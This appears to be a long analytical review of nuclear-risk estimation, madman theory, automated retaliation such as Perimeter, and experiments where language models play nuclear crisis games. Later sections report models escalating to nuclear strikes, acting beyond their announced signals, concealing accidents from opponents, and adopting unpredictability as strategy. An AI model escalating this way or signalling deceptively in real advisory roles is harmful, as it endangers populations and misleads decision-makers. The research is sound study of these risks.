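Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the anthropic shadow biases estimates from the historical record. One possible argument for this view uses a hypothetical 1,000 planets with a yearly nuclear war risk of 0.1% and 1,000 with a yearly risk of 5%, where any nuclear war kills everyone. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets and 16 of the more dangerous ones still have people. All the survivors see a record without nuclear war, as Ćirković and his colleagues would expect, but 98% of the surviving planets are the safer kind. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on therefore has good reason to think the risk is low, although people on the 16 more dangerous planets will reason the same way and be wrong.

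A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that there is only one Earth, and that nobody picked its inhabitants at random from a collection of planets. Philosophers disagree about when people may reason as if they had been picked that way. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for asteroids, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them. The small number of years since 1945, and the differences between them, are bigger problems for judging human reliability from the record.

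### Luck and near misses

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po, argues that luck helped to prevent nuclear use in some crises, and that officials and scholars who ignore its role become too confident that they can control future crises. A clean record doesn't distinguish luck from good judgment, since a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossroads has the same accident record as one who stops. Arkhipov's judgment on the submarine B-59 was not luck, but it was partly luck that an officer with his judgment was aboard.

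Near misses can help to separate the two drivers, because nuclear war usually requires several things to go wrong in turn, and history contains examples of the early steps. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, used this to estimate the yearly rate of full-scale war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like Cuba's. As Baum and colleagues set it out, he multiplied four numbers:

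1. the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, 0.06, from three events in 50 years
2. the chance that such an event becomes a crisis, about one in three
3. the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, between 10% and 50%
4. the chance that this use leads to full-scale war, also between 10% and 50%

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman based the first two numbers on history, though on very few cases. He had to guess the last two because the events they describe have never happened in such a crisis. The whole 25-fold range comes from those two guesses.

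False alarms provide far more cases. Barrett and colleagues used American figures for 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 signals a year, 999 in total, led to a "missile display conference", the first call among officers to investigate a possible attack. Six alarms went on to the next level, a "threat assessment conference", and none is known to have reached the third, at which officers brief the president. Staff dealt with more than 99% of alarms at the first step, which is solid evidence that this part of the system worked.

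Counting each alarm as a trial doesn't lower the upper limit on the yearly risk, because it divides the same seven years into more trials without adding information about how often a launch will happen. By the rule of three, 999 alarms without a launch put the chance of a launch below about 0.3% per alarm. At roughly 143 alarms a year, that still allows 0.43 launches a year, the same limit the rule gives for seven years without a launch (3/7). The alarms are informative because researchers know how far up the chain of command each one went.

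Researchers have to judge how close most near misses came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, but declined to score how close each came. If each incident had a 0.1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of escaping all 60 was 94%. At 1% each it was 55%, and at 5% each it was about 5%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against an average risk as high as 5% per incident, but it can't show whether the average was 1% or 0.01%. Historians can't settle this either. Lewis and colleagues think that many incidents came quite close, while the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since the Second World War.

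Even estimates made at the time are hard to check. According to Bob Woodward's account, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), American intelligence agencies estimated in the autumn of 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew from the city that November without being encircled, so the estimate was never tested.

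### Published estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, including false alarms, crises and leaders' decisions. They were unsure of most of the probabilities, so they gave each of these a range and had a computer draw values from the ranges 10,000 times. In the June 2013 preprint, the average result was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

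The top of the main range is 350 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on the ranges and trends than on particular values. Their alarm figures were about thirty years old, and they assumed that Russian systems behaved like American ones.

For a comparison with machines, the most revealing part of Barrett and colleagues' analysis is their estimate of the chance that a leader would launch on a mistaken warning of attack. Because no leader has ever done so, they used Laplace's starting belief. They knew of only one time when such a warning had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With one trial and no launch, Laplace's formula gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three. The estimate is that high because there is almost no evidence on how leaders behave at this point, so it should not be read as the next president's chance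 of starting a war by mistake. Barrett and colleagues say the weakness of the method may be most obvious here.

Baum and colleagues later built a wider model with 14 scenarios, covering deliberate first strikes as well as mistaken retaliation. They didn't estimate the probability of nuclear war because they thought an estimate would require so much guesswork that it would probably be badly wrong.

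For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters" for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. These annual figures are lower than the averages from Barrett's model, even though they cover every nuclear state. However, they leave out any war that kills fewer than 10 million people.

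Professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. At that rate, the world would have had a 75% chance of avoiding such a war for the past 81 years.

In a newer survey, the Atlantic Council questioned 447 people working in government, business, universities and other organisations in November and December 2025. It found that 78.5% expected no use of nuclear weapons in a conflict within ten years, according to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036*. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of experts. The survey's question was also less precise, and the answers can't be converted into a risk of 21.5%, because even if everybody had thought the risk was 40%, everybody could still have answered that nuclear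 use was unlikely.

A median can also hide enormous disagreement. At three Carnegie Endowment workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and forecasters estimated how hypothetical crises, each beginning with 25 deaths, would escalate. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, one participant's estimates implied an all-out war after about eleven seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Estimates did not depend on participants' expertise. Forecasters normally learn from their mistakes, but there have been too few nuclear uses and near misses to learn from.

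### What the record measures

A yearly risk of 1% could come from one dangerous crisis a year and a leader who makes the fatal error in 1% of crises, or from one dangerous crisis every fifty years and a leader who makes the error in half of them. The peaceful record would be equally likely in both cases, but the second leader is fifty times as likely to make the fatal error in a crisis. Observers would have to know how often crises happen, and how many of them other people stop before the leader has to choose, to tell the two cases apart.

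The absence of nuclear war since 1945 reflects the combined effect of leaders, the officers who check alarms, the procedures they follow, the forces that can retaliate, and the diplomacy that keeps crises rare, so it doesn't show how predictable any one person is. It also doesn't show that officers would recognise a real nuclear attack, because there hasn't been one since 1945.

This makes it hard to use the record as evidence for or against an AI commander. If a government replaced the leader with software and kept everything else, much of what had prevented war might remain, but it might not work as before. Officers who would question a drunk president might not question a machine, and an enemy afraid of a president's anger might behave differently towards software.

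Even leaders who keep the decision may soon make it in conditions that the record doesn't cover. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) share Singer's fear that AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. They think current systems could magnify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and flood decision-makers with information. If they are right, 81 years of command without such systems is weaker evidence of how reliable leaders will be when they use them.

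No AI system has held nuclear command, so there is no comparable record for machines. With no trials, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the risk, and Laplace's formula puts the risk in the first year at (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%. The formula would give the same 50% for a machine that wasn't connected to any weapon. The lack of a record therefore doesn't show that a machine would do worse than a person, though a government might reasonably refuse to hand over command without evidence, since it could not undo a mistake.

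## Whether unpredictable or automatic threats deter: theory and survey experiments

Governments don't always want their commanders to be predictable, because an enemy who can forecast a leader's moves can plan around them. Nuclear strategists have another reason to value uncertainty. If two countries could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so neither has much reason to believe the other's threats. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would accept the loss of New York to defend Paris.

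However, the enemy doesn't have to be certain of war. Let *C* be the harm nuclear war would do to the enemy, *V* the harm it would suffer by giving in, and *p* the probability it assigns to war if it refuses. It does better to give in when *p* × *C* is greater than *V*. If war would be a thousand times worse than giving in, any probability above 0.1% is enough. A threat that no sane leader would choose to carry out may therefore still work if there is some small chance that war will follow anyway.

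### Chance and madness

The economist Thomas Schelling looked for that chance in events that nobody fully controls, and called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers on one rope. If one threatens to jump unless the other obeys, the threat is hard to believe, because the jump would kill both. If he instead steps closer to the edge, he might slip, and the other may give in to get him to step back. A government can create a similar risk by putting its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

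The climber stays sane throughout, and his companion fears an accident rather than a decision. But the climber runs the same risk. If each crisis of this kind carries a 2% chance of war, the chance of at least one war in 35 crises is about 51%, even if the side using the tactic wins every crisis that ends peacefully.

According to *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019), Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued in a 1959 lecture that a blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". Ellsberg described two kinds of mad blackmailer. One is erratic, and his opponents think him "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is consistent and rational but has strange values, such as indifference to the cost of war, and anyone who knows those values can forecast his actions very well. The label "madman" therefore covers predictable leaders as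 well as unpredictable ones. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about America's enemies, not as advice.

### Nixon's alert and Khrushchev's threats

Richard Nixon hoped to end the Vietnam War this way. His aide H. R. Haldeman recalled him saying in 1968 that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", though Haldeman published this only ten years later.

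In October 1969 Nixon secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that alarmed Soviet leaders would push North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, explain why this failed. The administration chose forces whose movements the American public and allied governments would not notice, rather than ones suited to an attack on Vietnam. Soviet policymakers said in later interviews that they had noticed changes in American forces around the world but had no idea what the changes meant. Moscow did not change its position on Vietnam. Meanwhile, Strategic Air Command had to relax some of its peacetime safety rules, and a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons nearly had an accident.

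The alert made an American mistake more likely and gained nothing. But it is a poor test of whether apparent madness works, because the Soviet leaders didn't understand the signal. Even if they had understood it, they might not have believed it, since they knew Nixon as a shrewd politician who often exaggerated his intentions.

In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin and threatened war if they refused. He also made drunken nuclear threats at dinner. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". But Nixon, then vice president, watched him pound the table in Moscow and decided it was an act. Western governments held firm, and Khrushchev settled for a summit. He renewed his demand with Kennedy in 1961 and ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time it exploded that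 October, he had already dropped the demand and walled off West Berlin.

Seitz and Talmadge add that a threat works only if the enemy believes that giving in will end it. A leader who seems mad on every issue can't offer that assurance, because he is likely to make new demands whatever he gets. American officials saw Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein roughly this way. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003, although few other countries would have been strong enough to do either.

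### When apparent madness helped

McManus studied when apparent madness might succeed. Opponents may think that a leader weighs consequences but has extreme preferences, or that he does not weigh consequences at all. They may also see this on one issue or on every issue. She expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help most. Her example is Adolf Hitler in 1938, who at first seemed extreme only about uniting Germans in one state. Britain and France agreed to let him take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border regions of Czechoslovakia. They believed that he would fight for it and that getting it would satisfy him. It did not satisfy him, and he occupied Prague within six months.

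On this account, the most useful kind of madness is also the most predictable. McManus claims only that her four cases (Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam and Gaddafi) make the theory plausible.

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) then tested a larger set of leaders, measuring their reputations for madness from news reports. McManus (2020) corrected a coding error that had affected all the main results. The corrected data contain 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of leaders in one year. In these data, leaders who seemed mad were worse at deterring challenges. In an average pair, the chance that one country would start a military dispute with the other was 0.7%. Her estimates imply that this chance rose to about 6% if the target's leader had a strong reputation for madness, and to about 1.1% if the reputation was slight.

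McManus also studied whether the target responded with military action in 759 disputes. A strong reputation for madness in the leader who started the dispute raised the target's chance of responding from the average of 42% to about 59%. A slight reputation for madness helped that leader when their country held less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military strength. McManus thinks the harm comes from the problem of assurance, since opponents doubt that a mad leader will leave them in peace after they give in.

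The result for deterrence is the stronger of the two. It holds in almost all of McManus's alternative tests, although Saddam appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence it most. Leaders with strong reputations for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the harm they suffered is no longer statistically significant when she leaves out quotations from the news reports. Journalists may also call leaders mad because those leaders are already heading towards conflict. McManus reduced this problem, but couldn't eliminate it, by using each leader's reputation from the previous year and controlling for recent disputes.

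### Handing the response to a machine

A leader who can't pass for mad could instead try giving up the choice of whether to carry out a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must choose between swerving and crashing. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2017), an American politics blog, points out that this is the opposite of unpredictability, because everyone knows what will happen if the other driver keeps going.

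A computer that launches nuclear weapons automatically would be an extreme version of this. It doesn't fear retaliation, and it won't hesitate over the consequences unless its programmers make it.

The closest real example is Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", which still relied on people. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official still had to act, but he would have had strong evidence that his country was under nuclear attack and no superior to consult. Nobody knows how often such officials would have refused. Perimeter may still be active in some form.

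Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could do little to deter Washington. It may have been more useful for calming Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter's sensors measured shaking in the ground, so they were also harder to fool than the satellites that mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches during Petrov's shift.

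Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Perimeter was a defensive system. They worry that a government could instead use an automatic system for conquest, by invading a neighbour and announcing that a computer will launch if anyone comes to help.

### What British voters and politicians said

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments. They asked 800 British adults in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the British parliament (MPs) in October 2024 to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if they detect such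 an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order.

Members of the public read one of these versions, chosen at random, while the MPs read both in random order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO held back. The table compares the automatic threat with the one Putin controlled.

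| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.6 points higher) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points higher) |

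In the 2023 survey, the automatic version included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because people might be able to override a real system. Without it, the public still found the automatic threat more believable but was not significantly less willing to defy it.

The MPs were less willing to defy the automatic threat even though they thought Russia hardly more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The nine-point difference amounts to only about ten MPs, so the finding needs to be replicated. The August article reports more simply that automation made the threats more credible, which was true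 of the public but not of the MPs.

Making the nuclear threat explicit had a clearer effect on the MPs than automating it. They had also read a version in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons, and they put the chance of nuclear use in that version at 34.3%. Their estimate rose to 38.5% for an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control, and only slightly further, to 39.1%, for an automated one.

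Because the wording was randomly assigned, the surveys are good evidence that it changed people's answers. They can't show what a cabinet would do after a week of intelligence briefings and calls from allies, with British cities at risk. Respondents were also told as a fact that Putin had given the order. A real government would have to work out whether he had switched on such a system or was bluffing, and that doubt would matter a great deal in a crisis. The surveys also measured only what people believed about an automatic system, not how reliable one would be.

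The answers on mistakes also weaken the case that automation makes a threat more effective. Backing down is worth more when it removes more of the danger. In the 2023 survey, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it didn't. By these estimates, backing down removed no more of the danger with automation than without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might still push a government to give in. That would make sense if giving in ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off, but NATO would have to trust Putin to do so.

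### Keeping the enemy uncertain

Uncertainty about how a government would respond may help deter an attack, but the government needs to know that its own forces won't launch by mistake. Secrecy can sometimes achieve both. A president could write a rule stating exactly which attacks he would answer with nuclear weapons and show it only to his staff. They could then predict his decision, but the enemy couldn't. The rule could even include a random draw, so that he retaliated after only some attacks, and still forbid any launch without a confirmed attack. Software could follow such a rule at least as consistently as people.

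Brinkmanship doesn't allow this separation, because the accident that frightens the enemy is also a failure of one's own command. An automatic system makes the threat believable without an accident, but it removes the leader's chance to back out. If a leader's threat leaves a 10% chance that the enemy will cross the line, and the leader would then launch 5% of the time, the chance of nuclear war is 0.5%. Suppose that replacing the leader with a machine that always launches after a crossing halves the chance of a crossing to 5%. If the machine also has a 1% chance of launching by mistake when nobody has crossed, the chance of nuclear war is about 6%, twelve times as high as with the leader.

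A leader can also stop pretending to be mad, whereas a fault in a person or a machine remains after the crisis. In a London School of Economics blog post, McManus warned that seeming mad may bring some benefits but being mad is likely to cause strategic errors. The same would apply to software. One language model adopted unpredictability as a strategy in a simulated crisis, and such a strategy would make a real malfunction harder to recognise.

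## Crisis simulations played by language models and by human experts

When language models escalate often in simulated nuclear crises, the result is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 214 experts from universities, intelligence agencies, armed forces and government, who played in 48 teams. Those models are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current ones, but later researchers have mostly tested models without human players.

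The game was set near Taiwan in 2026, where small boats of China's maritime militia confronted an American carrier group. Each team advised the president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, teams planned what to do next. The two moves offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The models played the same game separately. For each simulated team, one model received descriptions of six players and wrote their discussion and decisions.

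GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, where a match means that the difference in how often they chose an action was not statistically significant. The two newer and more capable models therefore resembled the experts less. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for an action that both chose roughly half the time would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be significantly different, so the rates for some matched actions may still be far apart.

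The study's results were mixed, although people sometimes cite it as showing that models are more aggressive than experts. On the first move, all three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. On the second move there was no clear pattern. Surprisingly, adding the president's priorities to the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Perhaps the order mattered, since protecting American lives came first.

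The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the decisions, and Lamparth and colleagues found a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. A government that used such a simulation to forecast a foreign leader's actions would get much the same forecast for a cautious leader as for a reckless one. The simulation would also miss the kind of arguments between officers that seem to have mattered so much aboard B-59.

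### Simulated nations without human players

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models by having copies of each run all eight nations in a fictional world. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models escalated suddenly in ways that were hard to forecast, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases a nation launched nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

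One of the five models, GPT-4-Base, escalated more than the others. It had not been trained with human ratings to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it is a poor guide to the models companies sell. Rivera and colleagues also warn that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

They compare their findings with a 2021 study by Emery, who found that war games were more likely to end in nuclear use when computers took over much of the play. Emery suspected that the programs left out harms of war that are hard to quantify, and thought that players need to feel the seriousness of their decisions. This explanation fits older software well, because a program that adds up losses will ignore any loss its designers didn't enter. It fits language models less well because they learn from human writing, which often expresses horror at nuclear war. An explanation of their behavior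 has to account for why that horror shapes their choices in some games and not in others.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much more detailed game. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

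On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls its signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models didn't see. A limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850, and full-scale nuclear war was 1,000.

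The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, even just an alert, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the game replaced the action with one that was one to three steps more escalatory. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

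Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows the share of those 14 times that the model's country reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
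| Full-scale nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 14% in the last row includes two full-scale nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 did not choose. It chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes (725) in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. A few of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" the highest level, but his main text corrects this. Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike and that the side that struck first would probably survive.

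This means GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war, but it did run a serious risk of it. If the three sizes of accident were equally likely, an order for tactical strikes at 725 had up to a 5% chance of becoming a full-scale attack. At 950, where any accident led to the top level, the chance was up to 15%.

Claude's 14 appearances without a full-scale attack are also weaker evidence than they look. Even if all 14 were fully independent, they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 19%.

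### How many games included nuclear use

According to press reports, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne's paper gives 95% in one place as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and in another as the share in which at least one side reached 450 or higher.

Both of Payne's figures can be right. The appendices don't list the games one by one, but the percentages in the table give the counts. Of the 42 sides in the tournament, 41 reached nuclear signalling, so both sides did so in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, so at most 20 games reached 450.

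Not everything from 450 upwards is nuclear use. Levels 850 and 950 are threats, and the count also includes actions that rose above 450 by accident. Seventeen sides peaked at a nuclear strike and each game has two sides, so at least nine games included a strike. Another 15 sides peaked at a threat, and the table doesn't show whether they had launched a strike earlier. Payne appears to count only three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If so, at least 17 of the 21 games included a strike, or about 81%. That rate is still very high, but the evidence for it is less direct than the headlines suggested.

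### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline in their scenario and could last up to 40 turns. In these, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and in these it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won six. If the nine appearances in which it reached 450 had been distributed randomly among the 14, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 330.

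Something about the deadline games clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the deadline may not have been the only cause, because those games also had different stories. In one, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. In another, whichever side held more territory when time ran out would get a mining concession. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would have separated them.

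In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then ordered tactical strikes that escalated into all-out war. It described the strikes as "controlled" and limited to military targets. Gemini had wrongly forecast a conventional attack for that turn, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

The games with deadlines are more relevant to nuclear command. A president with eight minutes to respond to a warning faces a much tighter limit than any in the tournament, so a safety test that gives a model unlimited time would miss the conditions that matter most.

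### Signals, forecasts and concessions

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2's actions matched 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at escalation levels below 200, but only 27% of the time between 200 and 500 and 40% above 500. In nearly all the mismatches above 200, Claude went further than it had announced. An opponent who had learned to trust its signals early in a crisis would have been badly misled once nuclear weapons were involved.

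The models' forecasts of each other's actions measure predictability more directly. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual choice 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. GPT-5.2 seriously underestimated its opponent, by at least 200 points, in 11% of its forecasts, Gemini in 8% and Claude in 6%. These results show how well one model can forecast another. Nobody tested whether an experienced human analyst would do better or worse.

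Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy, much as the madman theory recommends, on 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. But Payne's profile of one of the two leaders called him cunning and dramatic, with a habit of keeping his enemies guessing, so a model that behaved erratically in that role was partly following its instructions. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each. That is good evidence that the profiles didn't determine everything, though it doesn't show how the models would have played without them.

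No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to total surrender. The mildest option the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of their actions. They did often de-escalate by moving to a less violent option.

Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. A side that conceded would usually lose territory to one that didn't, and the rules gave no points for avoiding a war. Human players might have refused to concede for the same reason. The tournament had no human control group, so it can't show whether the models or the game caused the absence of concessions.

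The same problem affects a result about accidents. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited the models to consider telling the other side, but none ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Such silence could be disastrous in a real crisis, but in this game an honest explanation would have given up the advantage the accident had produced.

### How a few words changed the level of escalation

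If a game's instructions can push models towards escalation, other instructions should be able to restrain them. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in a simplified version of Rivera's eight-nation game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. They ran the game ten times under each condition. Each action had a score, from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

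The first change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model gives each possible next word a score *z* and chooses it with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "negotiate" and "attack", and chooses "attack" 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it will choose "attack" about 1.2% of the time, and at 0.01 practically never. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33.

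A low temperature removes rare choices, whether good or bad. If the same model chose "attack" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would choose it 69% of the time at 0.5 and practically always at 0.01. A lower temperature therefore reduces variance but can leave bias unchanged, or even turn a tendency into a near certainty.

Their second change was to the instructions. Asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57%, to 2.76. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%, and adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. With the de-escalation request, no nation took any nuclear action, compared with about six nuclear actions in ten runs of the unmodified game. But a true rate as high as one run in four could still produce ten runs without nuclear action.

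Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that some of the alarming results came from careless use, but it didn't measure whether the simulated nations achieved their aims, so a government that surrendered at the first threat would have scored very well. If fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, a hawkish official or an enemy with access to the system could presumably use a similar number to increase it.

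### GPT-5.2 in three different games

Two other groups tested GPT-5.2 in 2026 and got results very different from Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crises and asked them to recommend one of five responses to each: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. There was no opponent to beat and no score. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the other side couldn't retaliate.

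| Test | What escalation gained | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Territory, at the risk of retaliation | Reached 450 or higher in 64% of appearances |
| Touchent | Certain victory, with no retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

These figures all depend on what the game rewards and how long it lasts, so none of them is GPT-5.2's true rate of nuclear use. A model with 20 turns has far more opportunities to use nuclear weapons than one that answers a single question. Payne's figure also includes nuclear threats. Threats were much more common than nuclear use in the benchmark too, at 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

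The options offered also affect the result. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their crises, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the subjects tested, including arms control, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real advisers would spend much of their time on proposals of this kind. Only one of the 40 alternatives had a nuclear element.

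Other changes affected the models' choices without altering the military situation. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but in only 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased GPT-5.2's rate of these recommendations by 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 changed far more in Payne's deadline games, which suggests that alarming wording alone doesn't explain that change.

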